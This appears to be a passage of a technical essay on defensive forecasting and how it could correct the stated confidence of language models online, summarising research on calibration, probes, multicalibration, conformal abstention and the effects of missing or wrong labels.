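The figure of 70% could come from a record of each witness's many earlier statements. Applying it to this dispute also requires judging that what the witnesses said reveals nothing else that would help a bettor beat the probabilities for their reliability. Because the dispute happens only once, no sequence of past outcomes tests that judgement.

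### Testing a forecaster whose probabilities change

A forecast for Saturday may change every day from Monday onwards. The standard Bayesian rule is to start with a probability distribution over all future weather and update it only by conditioning on each new outcome. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, finds this unrealistic for weather. By the second morning, the forecaster has learned far more than whether it rained on the first day, including data from weather stations around the world that the original distribution did not cover.

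Vovk proves that consistency alone does not limit how forecasts can change. For any sequence of outcomes and any sequence of forecasts that give every possibility some probability, one can imagine extra information that would make every change a correct Bayesian update. So no system of bets that is fair under every such explanation can produce a gain without risk of loss.

Betting can still provide evidence against the forecaster of a single event, even before the event takes place. Vovk lets Skeptic buy tickets at today's prices and sell them at tomorrow's. Suppose the forecast for Saturday alternates daily between 20% and 80%. At 20%, Skeptic spends a capital of 1 on five tickets and sells them the next day for 4. At 80%, Skeptic can also sell 20 tickets, since each can lose at most 0.2, and buy them back at 20% for a gain of 12. The capital is then 16 after two price changes, and it reaches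 1,024 after five. If the price changes reflected new information correctly, the probability of ever reaching this capital would be at most 1/1,024.

Repeated forecasts of one event provide less evidence of accuracy than forecasts of many events. In Vovk's example, someone decides every day whether to bet on the same final outcome, which is 1 with probability 0.4. The best decision is to choose 0 every day, but with probability 0.4 the outcome is 1. In that case, choosing 0 is wrong every day, however many days there are, and choosing 1 would have been right every day. The law of large numbers does not apply because all the decisions share one outcome.

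It does apply if forecasts look only $K$ days ahead and $K$ is much smaller than the number of days $N$. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, depending on the weather of the next $K$ days. Vovk proves that choosing the action with the smallest expected loss under the current forecasts leads to a total loss that is less than

$$2\sqrt{KN\ln(1/\epsilon)}$$

above that of any other strategy, unless Skeptic can multiply the initial capital by $1/\epsilon$. This holds for $\epsilon$ below 0.3 and assumes that the decisions do not influence the weather or the forecasts. For ten years of daily decisions with $\epsilon=0.01$, the average excess is below about 0.07 when $K=1$ and 0.19 when $K=7$. Week-ahead forecasts overlap, so ten years contain only about 520 separate weeks.

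### Bookkeeping and the inductive assumption

Perdomo and Recht call defensive forecasting bookkeeping, and they use a basketball player's free throws to show how bookkeeping differs from prediction. Anyone can calculate the player's past success rate, but using it as the probability of making the next throw requires the inductive assumption that whatever produces the successes and misses stays stable. Perdomo and Recht stress that no statistic of the past throws can establish this stability, and that the formal guarantees of defensive forecasting do not depend on it.

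Even without the assumption, the $M\sqrt T$ bound holds on every sequence, so it also covers future rounds as long as Forecaster keeps using the method. For a test covered by the bound with $M=1$ and $|v|=1$, the weighted errors over the next $m$ rounds add up to at most $\sqrt{T+m}+\sqrt T$, because the running total obeys the bound at both ends. After 10,000 rounds, the average over the next 10,000 is therefore at most about 0.024. For the next 100 rounds, the bound on the average is about 2, which is uninformative because no weighted error can exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore useful to someone who follows the forecasts for years, but not to someone who needs only tomorrow's forecast.

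A common form of the inductive assumption is that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Perdomo and Recht use it to bound the expected error on a new case. They run the forecaster through $n$ past cases, which produces a forecasting rule at every step, then pick one of these rules at random and apply it to the new case. If a test's total error over the past cases is at most $R$, its expected error on the new case is at most $R/n$. With $R=\sqrt n$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.01. It no longer applies if the new case comes from a different distribution, for instance because the climate has changed.

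Shafer sounds more confident than Perdomo and Recht about the resulting probabilities, but they agree on what the method does. According to Shafer, forecasters get their probabilities right by accounting well for past outcomes, not by seeing ahead. None of the three treats a passed test as evidence that the outcomes were random or that Forecaster found the process behind them. People must also make choices that the algorithm cannot. For Shafer, they must agree on which cases belong in the sequence, and for Perdomo and Recht, they must agree on which baselines make a good score meaningful. Agreeing on a sequence still does not supply the inductive assumption, because tomorrow's weather can belong to the same series of daily forecasts and be unlike any in the record.

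## Using defensive forecasting for the uncertainty estimates of AI systems

Many language models can state a confidence, such as 90%, along with an answer. Companies and users would like to use this number to decide which answers to trust without checking, but it is often too high. A model in regular use answers a long series of similar questions, and a checker can often find out later whether each answer was correct. A defensive forecaster could use these results to correct the stated confidence while the model is in use.

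### A forecaster for a model's answers

In each round, the language model receives a question, reasons about it in writing, gives an answer and states a confidence $c$. Forecaster sees $c$, the topic and the length of the reasoning, and announces a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. A checker (a person, a program or another model) later reveals the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language model stays unchanged.

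The designer has to choose the tests. A simple list of features is:

- the forecast $p$;
- the stated confidence $c$;
- one feature for each topic, equal to 1 for questions on that topic and 0 for all others;
- a feature equal to 1 if the reasoning is longer than some fixed number of words, and 0 otherwise.

If every question has exactly one topic, at most four features are nonzero in any round, and none exceeds 1, so the feature vector has length at most $M=2$.

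Suppose the running totals of errors times features are −50 for the forecast, +50 for the stated confidence, −5 for medicine and −10 for long reasoning. The last two are negative because medical answers and answers after long reasoning have been correct less often than Forecaster announced. Now the model answers a medical question after long reasoning and states a confidence of 90%. Skeptic's stake is

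$$S(p)=-50p+50\times0.9-5-10=30-50p ,$$

which is zero at $p=0.6$, so Forecaster announces 60%.

If the checker finds that the answer is wrong, the error is −0.6. Forecaster multiplies it by each feature and adds the results to the totals, which become −50.36, 49.46, −5.6 and −10.6. The next question with the same features and stated confidence would get a forecast of 56%, or 63% if the answer had been correct. Each round takes a few multiplications and one division, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the language model.

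These features cover only tests that are linear in the forecast and the stated confidence. The designer can add the Fermi–Sobolev kernel to check calibration at every level of the forecast, which raises $M$ from 2 to about 2.3.

### Small groups and rare failures

The $M\sqrt T$ bound limits the total error on any one topic, or among all answers with long reasoning, to $2\sqrt T$. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the questions, it has $gT$ cases, so its average error is at most

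$$\frac{M}{g\sqrt T}.$$

After a million questions, the bound on the average error is 0.02 for a group with 10% of the questions. If the forecasts in that group average 80%, between 78% and 82% of the answers are correct. For a group with 0.01% of the questions, the bound is 20, which gives no information because an average error can never exceed 1.

If the groups do not overlap, Forecaster can run a separate copy of K29 for each. If a copy's only feature is the constant 1, the total error over the group's $n$ cases is at most $\sqrt n$, and the average error at most $1/\sqrt n$. Adding the forecast, the stated confidence and the length of the reasoning as features doubles both bounds. Separate copies soon become impractical for overlapping groups, since ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations.

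Expert advice gives better bounds for small overlapping groups. If one of $N$ second-guessing experts adds a fixed amount $\epsilon$ to every forecast in a group of $n$ cases and copies Forecaster elsewhere, the group's average error is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{4\epsilon n}+\frac\epsilon2 .$$

With the best choice of $\epsilon$, this is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. If Forecaster doesn't know $n$ in advance, it can include ten experts for each group and direction of error, each with twice the $\epsilon$ of the one before. This raises the bound by at most 6%. With 1,000 groups and two directions of error, there are 20,000 experts. The table compares the bounds on the average error after a million questions.

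| Share of questions | Cases | Separate copies, one feature | K29 with $M=2$ | Experts for 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.24 |

Even the experts' bound is loose in the last row. If the group consists of 100 questions about drug overdoses, the forecasts could average 95% while only 71% of the answers are correct. There is no guarantee for a group that the designer did not list.

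Rare failures raise a different problem when the failure is the outcome itself. Let $y=1$ now mean that the model gave a dangerous answer, and suppose this happens 100 times in a million. A forecaster who always announces 0% has a total error of 100, well within $2\sqrt T=2{,}000$. The sharper bound for K29\* rules this out. With the constant 1 in place of the topics, $M$ is still 2, and the total error is at most $2\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}$. If $P$ is the sum of the forecasts, then

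$$|100-P|\le2\sqrt P ,$$

which forces $P$ to lie between 82 and 122. Forecaster therefore gets the overall rate of dangerous answers about right. The forecasts may still fail to pick out the dangerous ones, because announcing 0.01% every time also satisfies the inequality.

Before the first dangerous answer, the same inequality requires only that the forecasts add up to no more than 4, so Forecaster can announce 0% every time. The method corrects past errors and has nothing to correct until a failure has happened, so it is of little use against failures that must not happen even once.

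### How well calibrated language models are

Researchers usually measure a model's calibration by its expected calibration error (ECE), the binned calibration error divided by the number of cases. *Position* (2026) summarizes a growing literature in which models are often overconfident and can become less calibrated after training with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's calibration, but by less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct choices. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its final choice. On commonsense questions, the largest model, Qwen3-8B,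 was correct 80.5% of the time before training, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 83.8% but lowered the ECE only to 14.8 points, mostly because the model was correct more often. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy less, to 81.3%, but lowered the ECE to 6.0 points.

The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning, which did little to change that. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the written reasoning. The reasoning determines a model's choice before the model states it, so the model gives that choice a probability close to 1 whether or not it is correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the responses that a model already produces, and hardly any of these had well-calibrated confidence.

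In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found larger changes on unfamiliar tasks. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and asked them to state their confidence in words. For the smaller model, ordinary reinforcement learning left the ECE on mathematics almost unchanged, at 0.21, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.61 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

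In their own method, CALIBER, the model outputs one confidence estimate before its reasoning and another after its answer. Training compares the first estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether this particular answer is correct. The penalty for each is the squared difference, as in the Brier score. The table gives the results for the smaller model, along with the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy.

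| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| ECE, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| Accuracy, CALIBER | 78% | 38% | 63% | 5% |
| Brier score, CALIBER | 0.130 | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.163 |
| Brier score, constant forecast | 0.172 | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.048 |

CALIBER greatly reduced the calibration error on every task. But on GPQA and SimpleQA, a constant forecast would have scored better than the smaller model's stated confidence. The larger model beat the constant forecast on GPQA (0.205 versus 0.244) but not on SimpleQA, where it too was correct only 5% of the time.

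A forecaster who learned after each SimpleQA answer whether it was correct would not have stayed so far off. Suppose Forecaster's experts are the model's stated confidence and the 101 constant forecasts 0%, 1%, ..., 100%. If 5% of the answers are correct, the bound for expert advice guarantees a Brier score of at most 0.048 over the 4,326 questions, in any order.

A forecast can also have a low ECE and still be useless. One of the methods that Finlay and colleagues used for comparison gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as low as CALIBER's 0.022. But a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for CALIBER. The method was in effect assigning the model's average accuracy to every question, much like the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain.

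### Confidence from a model's internal states

A model's internal activations can contain a better calibrated estimate than the confidence it states. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast real events. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was correct 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was correct 44% of the time. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. The probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence, although the two were equally good at separating correct forecasts from wrong ones.

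Probes also worked on two general-purpose models not trained for this forecasting task. They lowered the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. The probes' calibration did not fully carry over to new material. On questions from another news source, the first model's probe had an ECE of 0.140, about three times its earlier value, though the model's stated confidence was still worse at 0.178. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, recalibrating the stated confidence of a model trained specifically for calibration gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the 0.143 from a probe.

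A company with access to the model's activations could give the probe's estimate to Forecaster as another feature. Forecaster would then correct the probe's estimates when the questions change. This design suits forecasts of real events well, because their outcomes eventually become known.

### Recalibration on a fixed data set

Most recalibration methods fit a correction to a batch of labeled answers and then apply it to new ones, assuming that new cases resemble the old ones. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a recent example for Qwen3-8B. In a separate query, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false, and used the relative probability of "true" as the original score.

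They then looked for combinations of group and score where this number differed most from the actual frequency of correct answers, and replaced the number with that frequency. The groups were question topics and properties of the written reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or corrected itself. Another language model read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it.

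Grouping answers by topic alone is not enough, because errors within a topic can cancel. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But the model was correct only 50% of the time when it had seriously considered more than one answer, and 90.6% of the time otherwise.

The table gives Brier scores on answers that were not used for fitting. The constant forecast again equals the model's accuracy on each benchmark.

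| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant forecast | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Same, fitted on PopQA | 0.269 | 0.337 | 0.212 | 0.109 |

The original score was worse than a constant on all four benchmarks, and correcting it by topic and reasoning gave the best results on each. Much of the gain from reasoning was possible without a second language model. When Fedorova and colleagues kept the topics but replaced the ten questions with the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however", the scores were 0.118, 0.148, 0.171 and 0.113. This supports including the length of the reasoning among Forecaster's features.

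In the last row, the new questions differ from the old ones. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of the PopQA questions correctly but 83% of the MMLU questions, so a correction fitted on PopQA lowers the forecasts too much on MMLU and makes them worse than the original score. This was the only failure of this kind among the twelve transfers between benchmarks. Corrections based on reasoning alone usually transferred better than those that also used topics.

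A forecaster does not have to know in advance which correction will transfer. On MMLU, the correction fitted on MMLU-Pro scored 0.119, almost as good as the one fitted on MMLU itself. A forecaster who treated the corrections from the three other benchmarks as experts, and learned each outcome, would also score at most 0.119 over the 4,126 test questions. Fedorova and colleagues suggest online multicalibration when labeled answers arrive over time, but they did not test it.

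Other batch methods try to avoid needing labels for the new questions. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) trains a probe on labeled answers to an old set of questions, then uses the probe's estimates in place of labels to adjust the confidence on the new set. This works only as far as the probe remains accurate there. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) adapts a probe while the model reasons, so that the model can stop early. Despite the title, its limit on the error rate is not an online guarantee, because it comes from a calibration step before deployment rather than from corrections made during use.

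### Online methods on streams of answers

No published experiment seems to have run K29, or any other method that guarantees calibrated probabilities on every sequence, on a stream of language-model answers, although the literature is large and one may exist. The theory of correcting another model's forecasts is well developed. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) studies forecasters who receive another model's probability in each round and aim to remove the part of that model's loss that comes from miscalibration. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* shows how to do this while also keeping the new forecasts calibrated.

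The closest experiment controls errors instead of forecasting probabilities. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that lets a model answer only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the model replies "I don't know". The goal is to keep the error rate among the answers given close to a target.

ExAUL chooses at random among 1,000 thresholds, giving more weight to those that have done well. It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers the system gives. When the system answers a question, every threshold at or below the answer's score would have led to the same answer, so the method can use one response from the user to evaluate all of them. This removes a factor of about 32 from the regret bound.

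Lee and colleagues ran ExAUL on answers from GPT-5.4 and a small Llama model, in streams of 60,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%. The questions came from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. When the two sets were mixed at random, GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0% with one fifth of the questions from Natural Questions and 13.8% with four fifths. The second rate misses the target but is consistent with the theorem, which for a stream of this length allows about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions above the target.

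Within each set, the error rate hardly depended on the mixture. It was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. The rates could differ between the sets because the guarantee covers only the whole stream. A defensive forecaster with a feature for each set would have a guarantee for each one. With $M=2$, the average error of its forecasts on a set with one fifth of the questions would be at most 0.041. The forecasts would not make the answers more accurate, but users could see that answers from the harder set are less reliable.

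Lee and colleagues also tested ExAUL against another AI agent, which watched the method's past decisions and chose questions to defeat it. The agent first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often, and then mixed in easy ones on which the model had low confidence. ExAUL still kept the error rate below its target of 20%. In simulated conversations with a target of 10%, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a system that always answered.

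### Missing and wrong labels

All these guarantees require someone to reveal the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo showed that Forecaster can handle late labels, but most answers from a deployed model may never get a label. The company can check a random sample instead. Suppose it checks 1% of a million answers and Forecaster learns only from those. With $M=2$, the average error on the 10,000 checked answers is at most 0.02. The checked answers may differ from the rest by chance, which adds at most another 0.02 in expectation. The bound for all answers is therefore 0.04, compared with 0.002 if the company checked every one.

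This works only if nothing that influences the answers depends on which ones the company will check. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses random labels of this kind for prediction sets and obtains guarantees even for adversarial data.

Voluntary feedback is riskier. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, but users are twice as likely to respond to a wrong answer as to a correct one. Only two thirds of the answers with feedback are then correct, so Forecaster will learn to announce about 67% instead of 80%, and more feedback of the same kind will not correct the error.

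Wrong labels cause a similar error. If $z_t$ is the checker's verdict and $y_t$ the truth, the weighted error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t f(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)=\sum_t f(x_t,p_t)(z_t-p_t)+\sum_t f(x_t,p_t)(y_t-z_t).$$

The forecaster controls only its calibration against the checker's labels, so the checker's mistakes can still bias the forecasts. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the checker was a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human judges on 91.69% of about 4,300 answers. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, they would shift the average forecast by 8 percentage points. If they also all fell within a tenth of the questions, forecasts for that group could be off by 83 points.

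Even a simple rule can mislabel answers. For TriviaQA and PopQA, Fedorova and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer after minor formatting changes, so a correct answer that was worded differently could count as wrong. For questions that people cannot easily check, the forecasts are probabilities that the checker will approve the answer, which may be quite different from the probability that the answer is correct.

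### Data that change or react to the forecasts

Forecaster also has to keep updating after deployment, because once the updates stop, its forecasts come from a fixed rule and are as vulnerable to new questions as a batch correction is. K29 never discards old errors, even though a new version of the language model may make them irrelevant. In the first experiments with K29, forecasts stalled near 50% for this reason. The company can limit the problem by adding a feature for the model version or starting a new copy of Forecaster with every release.

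If the updates continue, the guarantee still holds after changes that would invalidate a batch correction. Users cause some of these changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, found that a user who tries to persuade a model can worsen its calibration during a conversation. A designer who expects this can add features for the number of turns and whether the user has disagreed with the model.

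The forecasts can also change the outcomes. Suppose a system lets the model try again whenever the forecast is below 60%, and the checker judges the final answer. Suppose also that 80% of answers are correct with a second attempt and 50% without one. No fixed forecast is right, because anything below 60% leads to 80% correct answers and anything else leads to 50%. A batch correction fitted before the company introduced second attempts would give a forecast of 50%, which would now be 30 percentage points too low.

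A smoothly calibrated forecaster would settle close to 60%. About a third of its forecasts would fall just below the threshold and two thirds at or just above it, so the share of correct answers would be

$$\tfrac13\times0.8+\tfrac23\times0.5=0.6 .$$

The forecasts then match the overall frequency, even though the outcomes depend on them. K29's forecasts do not have to be secret, so the system can show them to users before anyone checks the answer, or use them to decide whether to make a second attempt.
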